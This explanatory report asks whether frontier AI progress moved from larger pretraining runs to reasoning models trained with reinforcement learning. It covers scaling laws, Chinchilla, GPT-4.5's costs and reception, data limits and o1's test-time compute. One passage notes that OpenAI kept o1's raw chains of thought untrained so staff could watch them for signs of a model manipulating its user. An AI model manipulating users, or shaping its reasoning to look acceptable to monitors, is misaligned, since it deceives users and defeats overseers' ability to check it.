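# Did frontier AI progress shift from larger models to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning?

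## How frontier models are trained, and what a shift would mean

Frontier models are the most capable large language models of their time. Large language models are computer programs that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. From 2018 to 2023, the companies that build frontier models made progress mainly by training each new model with far more computing power than the last, always on the task of predicting the next bit of text. This method is called pretraining. Late in 2024, many observers began to argue that adding computing power to pretraining no longer yielded worthwhile gains, and that progress now came from reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason at length before they answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is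 (still) not plateauing*, argues that it kept working while most of the attention was elsewhere. Judging between these views requires knowing how training works and what it costs.

### The two stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 1.4 tokens per word in the web pages they used. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and GPT-4 has about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Given some text, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters,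 which are the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters after each batch to make the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the right answers. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may answer a question with a list of similar questions.

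Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Researchers still dispute whether RL also adds abilities that the base model lacked.

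### Counting the computing power

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Running a model forward over one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put the cost at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

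*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3 as having 175 billion parameters and training on 300 billion tokens. At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³, floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine that did a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to do that many.

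The formula is approximate. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and the same 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 5.76 × 10²³ with a more detailed method. An error of one-eighth hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred.

### Measuring what pretraining achieves

Developers score a base model by its pretraining loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. A perfect predictor would score zero. Raschka explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", "like" 1/2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 1/4 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.39.

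Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. It is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.39, or about 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent, and OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist, reports the loss as log-perplexity. Scores are comparable only on the same test text, because some text is easier to predict, and only after correcting for differences in tokenization.

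Pretraining loss measures only the base model and, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the RL stage. This matters for the argument over a shift because a company could double its models' success at mathematics through RL without changing the loss.

### The scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and looked for a formula that would predict the loss. They found that details such as the number of layers made little difference. What counted was the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and the loss fell as a power law in each. For compute, spent in the best way, the law was

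loss = (constant / compute)^0.05

An exponent of 0.05 is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). A hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%. The table applies the law to an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 3.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 21% |
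| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 29% |

The table shows both steady progress and clearly diminishing returns, so two people could describe it in opposite ways. Each tenfold increase in compute brings the same 11% reduction, with no sign of a limit, and the points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. But the first increase took 9 extra units of compute and the last took 900, for a smaller absolute reduction. Per unit of compute, the last increase achieved less than a hundredth as much as the first.

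Which description sounds right depends on how fast budgets grow. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. While that growth continues, loss falls at a constant rate each year, but the cost rises about eightyfold in five years. So when people in the industry say that progress has hit a wall, the curve may have bent, or the next point on it may have become too expensive.

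Loss doesn't directly measure the abilities that users want from a model. Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "diminishing returns with increasing scale", and in the same discussion warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. They also knew that the straight-line trend in loss couldn't continue forever. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss. Their very uncertain estimate of this minimum for web text was 1.7. If that is right, a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 is an improvement of only 5%, but it removes a third of the model's avoidable error.

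### The correction of 2022

Along with their 2020 scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues wrongly recommended putting most extra compute into more parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry did roughly this, training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing budget. They attributed their disagreement with the 2020 experiments partly to the training schedule, which gradually reduces the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule length for every model and judged shorter training by readings taken partway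 through a run. The adjustments had not yet shrunk at that point, so shorter training looked worse than it would have with a schedule of matching length. This distorted the estimate of how much additional data improves a model.

Their formula also has the floor built in:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The next term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for training on finite data. For a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where α times the model penalty equals β times the data penalty. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 re-examination, calculates a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter when both exponents are about 0.35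 and B is about 2.85 times A, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

With that ratio and those exponents, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. This is the same sort of curve as before, and the figure is larger than 11% only because it is measured from the floor instead of from zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice with a model called Chinchilla. It used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60.0%. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 compared with Gopher's 7.75, which means its loss was about 4% lower. They trusted the Wikipedia comparison less because four times as much training text is more likely to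 include the test articles. They also compared only one pair of large models, though Chinchilla did better on nearly everything they tried.

After Chinchilla, "larger models" and "more pretraining" no longer meant the same thing, because a developer can put more compute into pretraining while making the model smaller. A smaller model also costs less to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues stressed, and that saving can justify training it less efficiently. A company that releases a smaller model than its last one has therefore not necessarily given up on pretraining.

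### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT series shows the laws in practice. OpenAI raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates such figures from public evidence because the companies seldom publish them. GPT-1 appeared in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. A hundred times the GPT-3 figure worked out above is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 of roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵.

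From GPT-1 to GPT-4, three 100-fold increases multiplied training compute by a million. Under the 2020 scaling law, that only halves the loss. Yet GPT-1 could barely stay on topic for a paragraph, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had abilities that their developers discovered only after the public tried the models. This history is the best argument for reading the curve as steady progress, and it is why so many people expected another 100-fold increase to bring a similar improvement. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4.

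### Reasoning models

The alternative to a larger pretraining run has three ingredients, which are easy to run together.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it must answer at once, it does no more work on a hard problem than on an easy one. Writing out steps first lets it do more computation and use the earlier steps as notes. These chains can be long. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and the version released that May used about 23,000.

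Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to write chains of thought that solve problems. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and an automatic check determines whether each attempt succeeded, either by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the program's tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This provides much less information per token than pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that each pretraining token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 by the end. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit for an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens or more. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Learning whether a proof works, for example, is more useful than learning the exact wording of a message-board comment.

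Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens, and a hundred times that for one of 10,000. Training happens once, but every answer requires more test-time compute. About 90 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as GPT-3's entire training run. Training and answering also partly overlap, since in RL the model has to write out all its attempts, and generating that text uses much of the training compute.

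### Three questions

"Did progress shift?" runs together three questions that need separate answers:

- Where did the extra computing power go?
- Where did the gains in ability come from?
- Had larger or better pretraining stopped paying?

The answer about computing power depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's figures for training compute cover only the final training run, leaving out experiments and failed runs, which may well cost more. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, when the original took 90 to 100 days. A company with access to such a data center can use far more compute without making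 any single run larger. If a large model writes training text for a small one, it is also unclear which model's total should include the compute used to write it.

Gains are harder still to trace. Epoch AI notes, in a study of whether progress sped up, that companies increased test-time compute, used more RL and had their models write long chains of thought within the same few months, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gets around this problem by holding the quality of the base model fixed and measuring how much ability still rises. It covers 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.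 Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public-parameter models as a group. So about half of the improvement came without any improvement in the base model's predictions, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%, and the rest accompanied better base models. Ivanov doubts that this result applies directly to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is a reason not to expect all the gains to have one source.

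"Stopped paying" could mean that spending more on pretraining no longer lowers the loss, that the loss falls but the models don't get more useful, or that pretraining works as well as ever but spending the money on something else improves models more. Only the first two should be called a wall. The third is easy to mistake for one from outside, because in all three cases the company stops making its pretraining runs larger.

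Epoch AI's figures show how that mistake could happen. Until about September 2024, most language models got about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. If those amounts are 100 units and 1 unit, tripling pretraining takes 200 more units, while tripling post-training takes 2 more. Epoch AI judges that with the new reasoning methods, the extra 2 units improved models at least as much as the extra 200. Any sensible company would add the 2 first. For a while, then, nearly all the compute would still be in pretraining and most of the new gains would come from RL, even though pretraining would still deliver the gains the scaling laws predicted. RL's advantage shrinks as its share of compute grows. Once RL also takes 100 units, tripling it takes 200 more, and a larger pretraining run is competitive again.

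Pretraining can also improve without growing, because better data or a better mixture of it can lower the loss for the same number of FLOP. Raschka expects some of the future gains to come from dull work of this kind, such as deciding how much code to include. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's published loss figures have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted those figures against dates, but Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would help show how much of the fall came from more compute and how much came from using it better.

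## GPT-4.5: what a much larger pretraining run bought

Doubts about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI developed under the code name Orion, began months before its release. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT models were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its methods to compensate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the site's sources said Orion was better than GPT-4 with language but not reliably better at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press coverage, adds that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but that the finished model's lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.

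Bloomberg then reported similar trouble at three companies, in an article that NDTV carried. Orion had missed OpenAI's targets when its first round of training ended in September, and did poorly on coding questions it hadn't seen before. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release the model, but it never did.

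All of this reporting relied on anonymous sources, but their accounts agreed. In December, Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had made several training runs costing about half a billion dollars each. The new model performed better than OpenAI's existing ones, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. In *The $19.6 billion pivot*, Kahn (2025) cited two former employees who said OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5.

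Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, offered a theory to explain the reports. He had already told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, as quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. In December he said at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while data does not, "because we have but one internet", according to the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*. He compared data to a fossil fuel. He suggested that agents and synthetic data (training text written by AI models) might come next, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

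That argument was about the supply of text, and it is compatible with a scaling law that holds for anyone who has enough. Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, said the field had returned to an age of research, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

### The model OpenAI released

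OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. The company didn't publish the model's training compute, but Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that it was "at that next order of magnitude". That fits OpenAI's convention that a whole version number represents a hundredfold increase in compute and a half step represents a tenfold increase.

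Hardware estimates give a rough check on GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for a large run, the total was between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 used between 6 and 27 times as much, with ten times a sensible guess.

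The model was also expensive to use. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chat model at the time, cost $2.50 and $10, and the reasoning model o1 cost $15 and $60.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) gives its scores beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, here at its highest effort setting.

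| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. In mathematics, it solved 11 problems out of 30, up from about 3, which would have been an excellent result a year earlier. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, solved about 26, so a much larger pretraining run was the wrong way to get a model that was good at mathematics.

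GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini at factual recall. On SimpleQA, o3-mini answered 15% of the questions correctly and 80% incorrectly, while GPT-4.5 answered 37% incorrectly. This is what one would expect, since a model can work out a proof step by step but can only name the winner of an obscure prize if it has stored the fact, and larger models store more. In programming, o3-mini was much better at fixing bugs, but GPT-4.5 was three times as good at the freelance jobs. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. That is a real preference but not an overwhelming one, given that GPT-4.5 cost fifteen to thirty times as much.

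On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it said it was unsure whether to keep offering the model to developers. About six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw the model, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on the model's reception.

Other companies' biggest models didn't lead either. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training. Epoch AI estimated its compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times GPT-4's, and found that the model did not clearly outperform its best rivals. xAI used far more compute for Grok 3, an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

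These comparisons don't separate the effect of compute from the skill of the developers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". When a large model loses to a smaller one from a better team, that is evidence that methods matter, but it doesn't show what the same team would have gained from more compute. GPT-4.5 is a better case for answering that question.

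There are three possible explanations for GPT-4.5's reception. Returns to pretraining may have been lower than the scaling law predicted. They may have matched the prediction but been too small to justify the price. Or a shortage of data, engineering problems or the cost of serving the model may have limited it.

### Did returns fall below the scaling law?

The most striking comparison in the press reports, between the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the step from GPT-4 to Orion, is also the least fair, because the first step increased compute a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. The 2020 scaling law predicts about half as large a fall in loss for the tenfold increase.

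Bloomberg's sources found Orion's improvement smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although by OpenAI's convention that step was also about a tenfold increase in compute. This is more troubling for defenders of pretraining. However, the sources were comparing Orion with OpenAI's models of late 2024, which had benefited from a year and a half of better post-training since GPT-4. That post-training had already delivered part of the improvement people expected from a new base model.

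When Kantrowitz asked Chen whether returns had started to tail off, Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models, and the model matched the projection. Chen was promoting a product that day, but members of the training team also said in a later OpenAI podcast, quoted in *GPT-4.5*, that loss on unseen text still scaled predictably. They preferred to test on OpenAI's internal code, because no copy of it exists on the internet for a model to memorize. Outsiders had to rely on benchmark scores to check these claims.

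*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 family to check whether GPT-4.5 performs as well as a larger pretraining run would predict. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differ mainly in compute and only slightly in method. The essay fits a line relating compute to benchmark scores, extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 scores on or above the line.

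This is limited evidence. It relies on extrapolating to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model, and OpenAI may have had better methods than Meta, which would hide a modest weakening in the returns to compute. An estimate by Epoch AI suggests that returns did weaken. It lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI appears to have inferred from the model's benchmark scores. This means GPT-4.5 scored like an efficient model trained with perhaps a third of its likely compute. But this method misses the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by a factor of five, so the gap could be estimation error.

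So a small shortfall is possible, but there is no good public evidence of a large one. The clearest testimony for a large shortfall is about Claude 3.5 Opus and comes from one anonymous person.

### Small returns for the price

The cost of a single run is easier to estimate than its benefits. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At an assumed rental price of $1.00 to $1.50 per chip-hour, that run would have cost $54 million to $90 million. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Multiplying the low ends of all its ranges gives $130 million, the high ends $1.2 billion, and the geometric means about $390 million. Epoch AI has a firmer estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

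| Model | Release | Chip-hours | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 54–60 million (A100) | $54–90 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 86–396 million (H100) | about $390 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 246 million (H100) | $490 million |

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year. They have grown a little more slowly since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which is about a doubling each year.

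The companies could afford to spend half a billion dollars on one experiment. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 8% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The trouble was that the same money bought more elsewhere. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, yet they were as good or better because of higher-quality data late in training and improved post-training. o3-mini followed, at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's price. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Sonnet 3.6, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Thomas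 Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, told Kahn that most companies now saw "lower hanging fruit" in reasoning models.

Prices per token make reasoning models look somewhat cheaper than they are, because a chain of thought adds output tokens. An output token from o1 cost two-fifths as much as one from GPT-4.5, so o1 was more expensive once its chain of thought made the output more than 2.5 times as long, which easily happened on hard problems. Even with a very long chain of thought, o3-mini was still cheaper, because its tokens cost a fiftieth as much as GPT-4.5's.

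This explanation fits the evidence best. It is consistent with the scaling law still holding, and it explains why GPT-4.5 found few buyers even though it improved on its predecessor everywhere.

### Data, engineering and serving

Even so, the run might have gone better with more data. One of the people who trained GPT-4.5 said in the podcast that *GPT-4.5* quotes that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 OpenAI had become "much more data bound" in some respects. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on too little code to train on.

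In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Their median date is 2028, when a training run could use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as GPT-4. The researchers had previously forecast an earlier date. Epoch AI explains that they pushed it back because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be good training text and because models can train on the same text several times.

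A run like GPT-4.5's would need perhaps a quarter to two-thirds of the distinct tokens available. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, and ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the tokens, or 41 trillion. That is a seventh of the estimated stock of 300 trillion, but the estimate includes an allowance for repetition, which raised it by a factor of two to five. Without that allowance, there are perhaps 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. Much of that text is also forum chatter, while OpenAI lacked code and mathematics.

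Repeating the same text only helps up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, after which the gains fell off quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models on just 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With too many passes, the models began to memorize and their loss on new text rose. Making them larger didn't help, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Techniques such as penalizing memorization or averaging several models can get a good deal more out of the same data. Still, the long-run problem Sutskever described is real because, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out, web text grows roughly linearly while computing power grows exponentially.

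OpenAI hired programmers and mathematicians to create more training text by writing out solutions and explaining their thinking, according to the Wall Street Journal extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would produce about 7 million tokens daily. At that rate, they would need nearly five months to write a billion tokens and about 5,000 years to match GPT-4's training set. Such writing can fill particular gaps in the training data, but it is too slow to replace text from the internet.

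Synthetic data is much faster to produce than human-written data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained Orion partly on text from GPT-4 and o1, and that one OpenAI employee worried Orion would come to resemble those models. Anthropic was more optimistic, telling Kahn that synthetic data remained "highly promising" and that data was "a solvable problem rather than a fundamental limitation".

The engineering was hard. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said no single cluster was big enough, so the company had to spread the run over several. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the podcast, records frequent hardware failures early in the run and a project that took hundreds of people about two years. One bug caused a crash every hundred or thousand steps, along with other symptoms that looked unrelated. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest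 votes went to the correct one, a fault in the simple summation function of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks.

These stories explain why the model was late, but not why it would be weak. The team said some of its changes during the run worked better than expected, and Chen told Kantrowitz that stopping and restarting was normal for all of OpenAI's large models.

Serving costs are a more convincing obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts guessed GPT-4.5 had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with guesses of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. A model that size needs many chips for every conversation, and OpenAI wanted those chips for other work. Size was also an obstacle to training GPT-4.5 to reason, the obvious next step, because at $150 per million tokens, a 10,000-token chain of thought would cost a developer $1.50 per answer. OpenAI withdrew the model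 from developers without offering them a reasoning version, so the public never saw how much its extra knowledge would help when combined with RL.

### Paused or exhausted

Several people close to the work replied that pretraining had only paused. Bob McGrew, who preceded Chen as OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", as Transformer reports. Log-linear returns are the steady gains that scaling laws describe for each tenfold increase in scale. Reasoning was still new enough to improve much faster. McGrew expected companies to return to pretraining once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

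Others pointed to hardware. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the data centers needed for 100 times GPT-4's compute took time to build, and advised people to "let the labs cook". Josh You calculated for the publication Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of the around 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. It would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. You called that "pretty irresponsible" and expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027.

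Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, argued that people were judging scaling by its first step. The largest training systems were growing about twelvefold every two years, so those of 2028 would be around 1,700 times as powerful as GPT-4's hardware of 2022. GPT-4.5 was the first of the three steps between them, and one step had never been enough to produce a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

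The case for returning to larger pretraining runs is also economic. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that because a company pays for long chains of thought with every answer, at some point it becomes cheaper to train a bigger model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens. Pretraining also improves a model in all subjects at once, while RL has to cover them more or less one by one.

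I don't think any of this answers Sutskever, though, because new data centers don't provide new text. At GPT-4's balance of text and compute, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 90 trillion tokens, which is within the range of estimates for all the distinct, usable public text in the world. The GPT-4.5 team hoped to get more out of each token through a series of improvements of "10% here, 20% there". Ten gains of 15% would together be worth a fourfold increase in data.

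## OpenAI's o1 and o3: models trained to think for longer

OpenAI had found another way to improve its models well before it released GPT-4.5. On September 12, 2024, it released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. The full version followed on December 5. Two weeks later OpenAI announced test results for a successor, o3.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the method briefly. Through RL, o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first wasn't working. OpenAI called the process highly data-efficient and said the constraints on scaling it "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

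OpenAI didn't disclose o1's RL algorithm, the problems it was trained on, its size, or the amount of compute used. It didn't name the base model either, though outsiders generally assume it was GPT-4o. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a set of reasoning tests, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI had picked one undisclosed setting for how long o1-preview thought, and developers couldn't change it.

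OpenAI also hid the chains of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. One reason was safety. Staff might want to read the raw text for signs that a model was manipulating its user, which works only if nobody has trained the model to make that text look acceptable. OpenAI therefore didn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies, and didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. Another reason was competitive advantage, because text from a reasoning model is good training material for other developers' models. Microsoft later trained its Phi-4-reasoning model on data from o3-mini, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

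### Two charts and a mathematics contest

OpenAI's evidence that the method would scale was a pair of charts showing o1's accuracy on AIME problems, with one attempt at each. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against test-time compute. In both charts, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain takes far more compute than the last, as in pretraining. Developers now had two new quantities to increase, at a time when the next increase in pretraining was very expensive. OpenAI put no amounts of compute on the axes, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute was used, and outsiders later had to estimate the slopes from the pictures.

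The shape of the curve alone is weak evidence of reasoning. ARC Prize pointed out that crude trial and error produces similar curves, as long as there is a way to recognize a right answer. The scores are better evidence. OpenAI reported the following scores for the 2024 AIME, in which each paper has 15 problems.

| Model and method | Average solved, out of 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 12% |
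| o1, one answer | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers according to a learned scorer | 13.9 | 93% |

The last score would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came when o1 gave a single answer. Voting and re-ranking added another 19 points but used up to a thousand times the compute. (OpenAI's appendix lists GPT-4o's single-answer score as 9.3%, not 12%, but the difference hardly affects this comparison.)

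### Ways to spend test-time compute

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to write a longer chain of thought, as OpenAI trained o1 to do.

A developer can also have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works when the wrong answers vary enough that the right one is the most common. It doesn't work if the model usually makes the same mistake, and it helps little if the model is rarely right. In OpenAI's appendix, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

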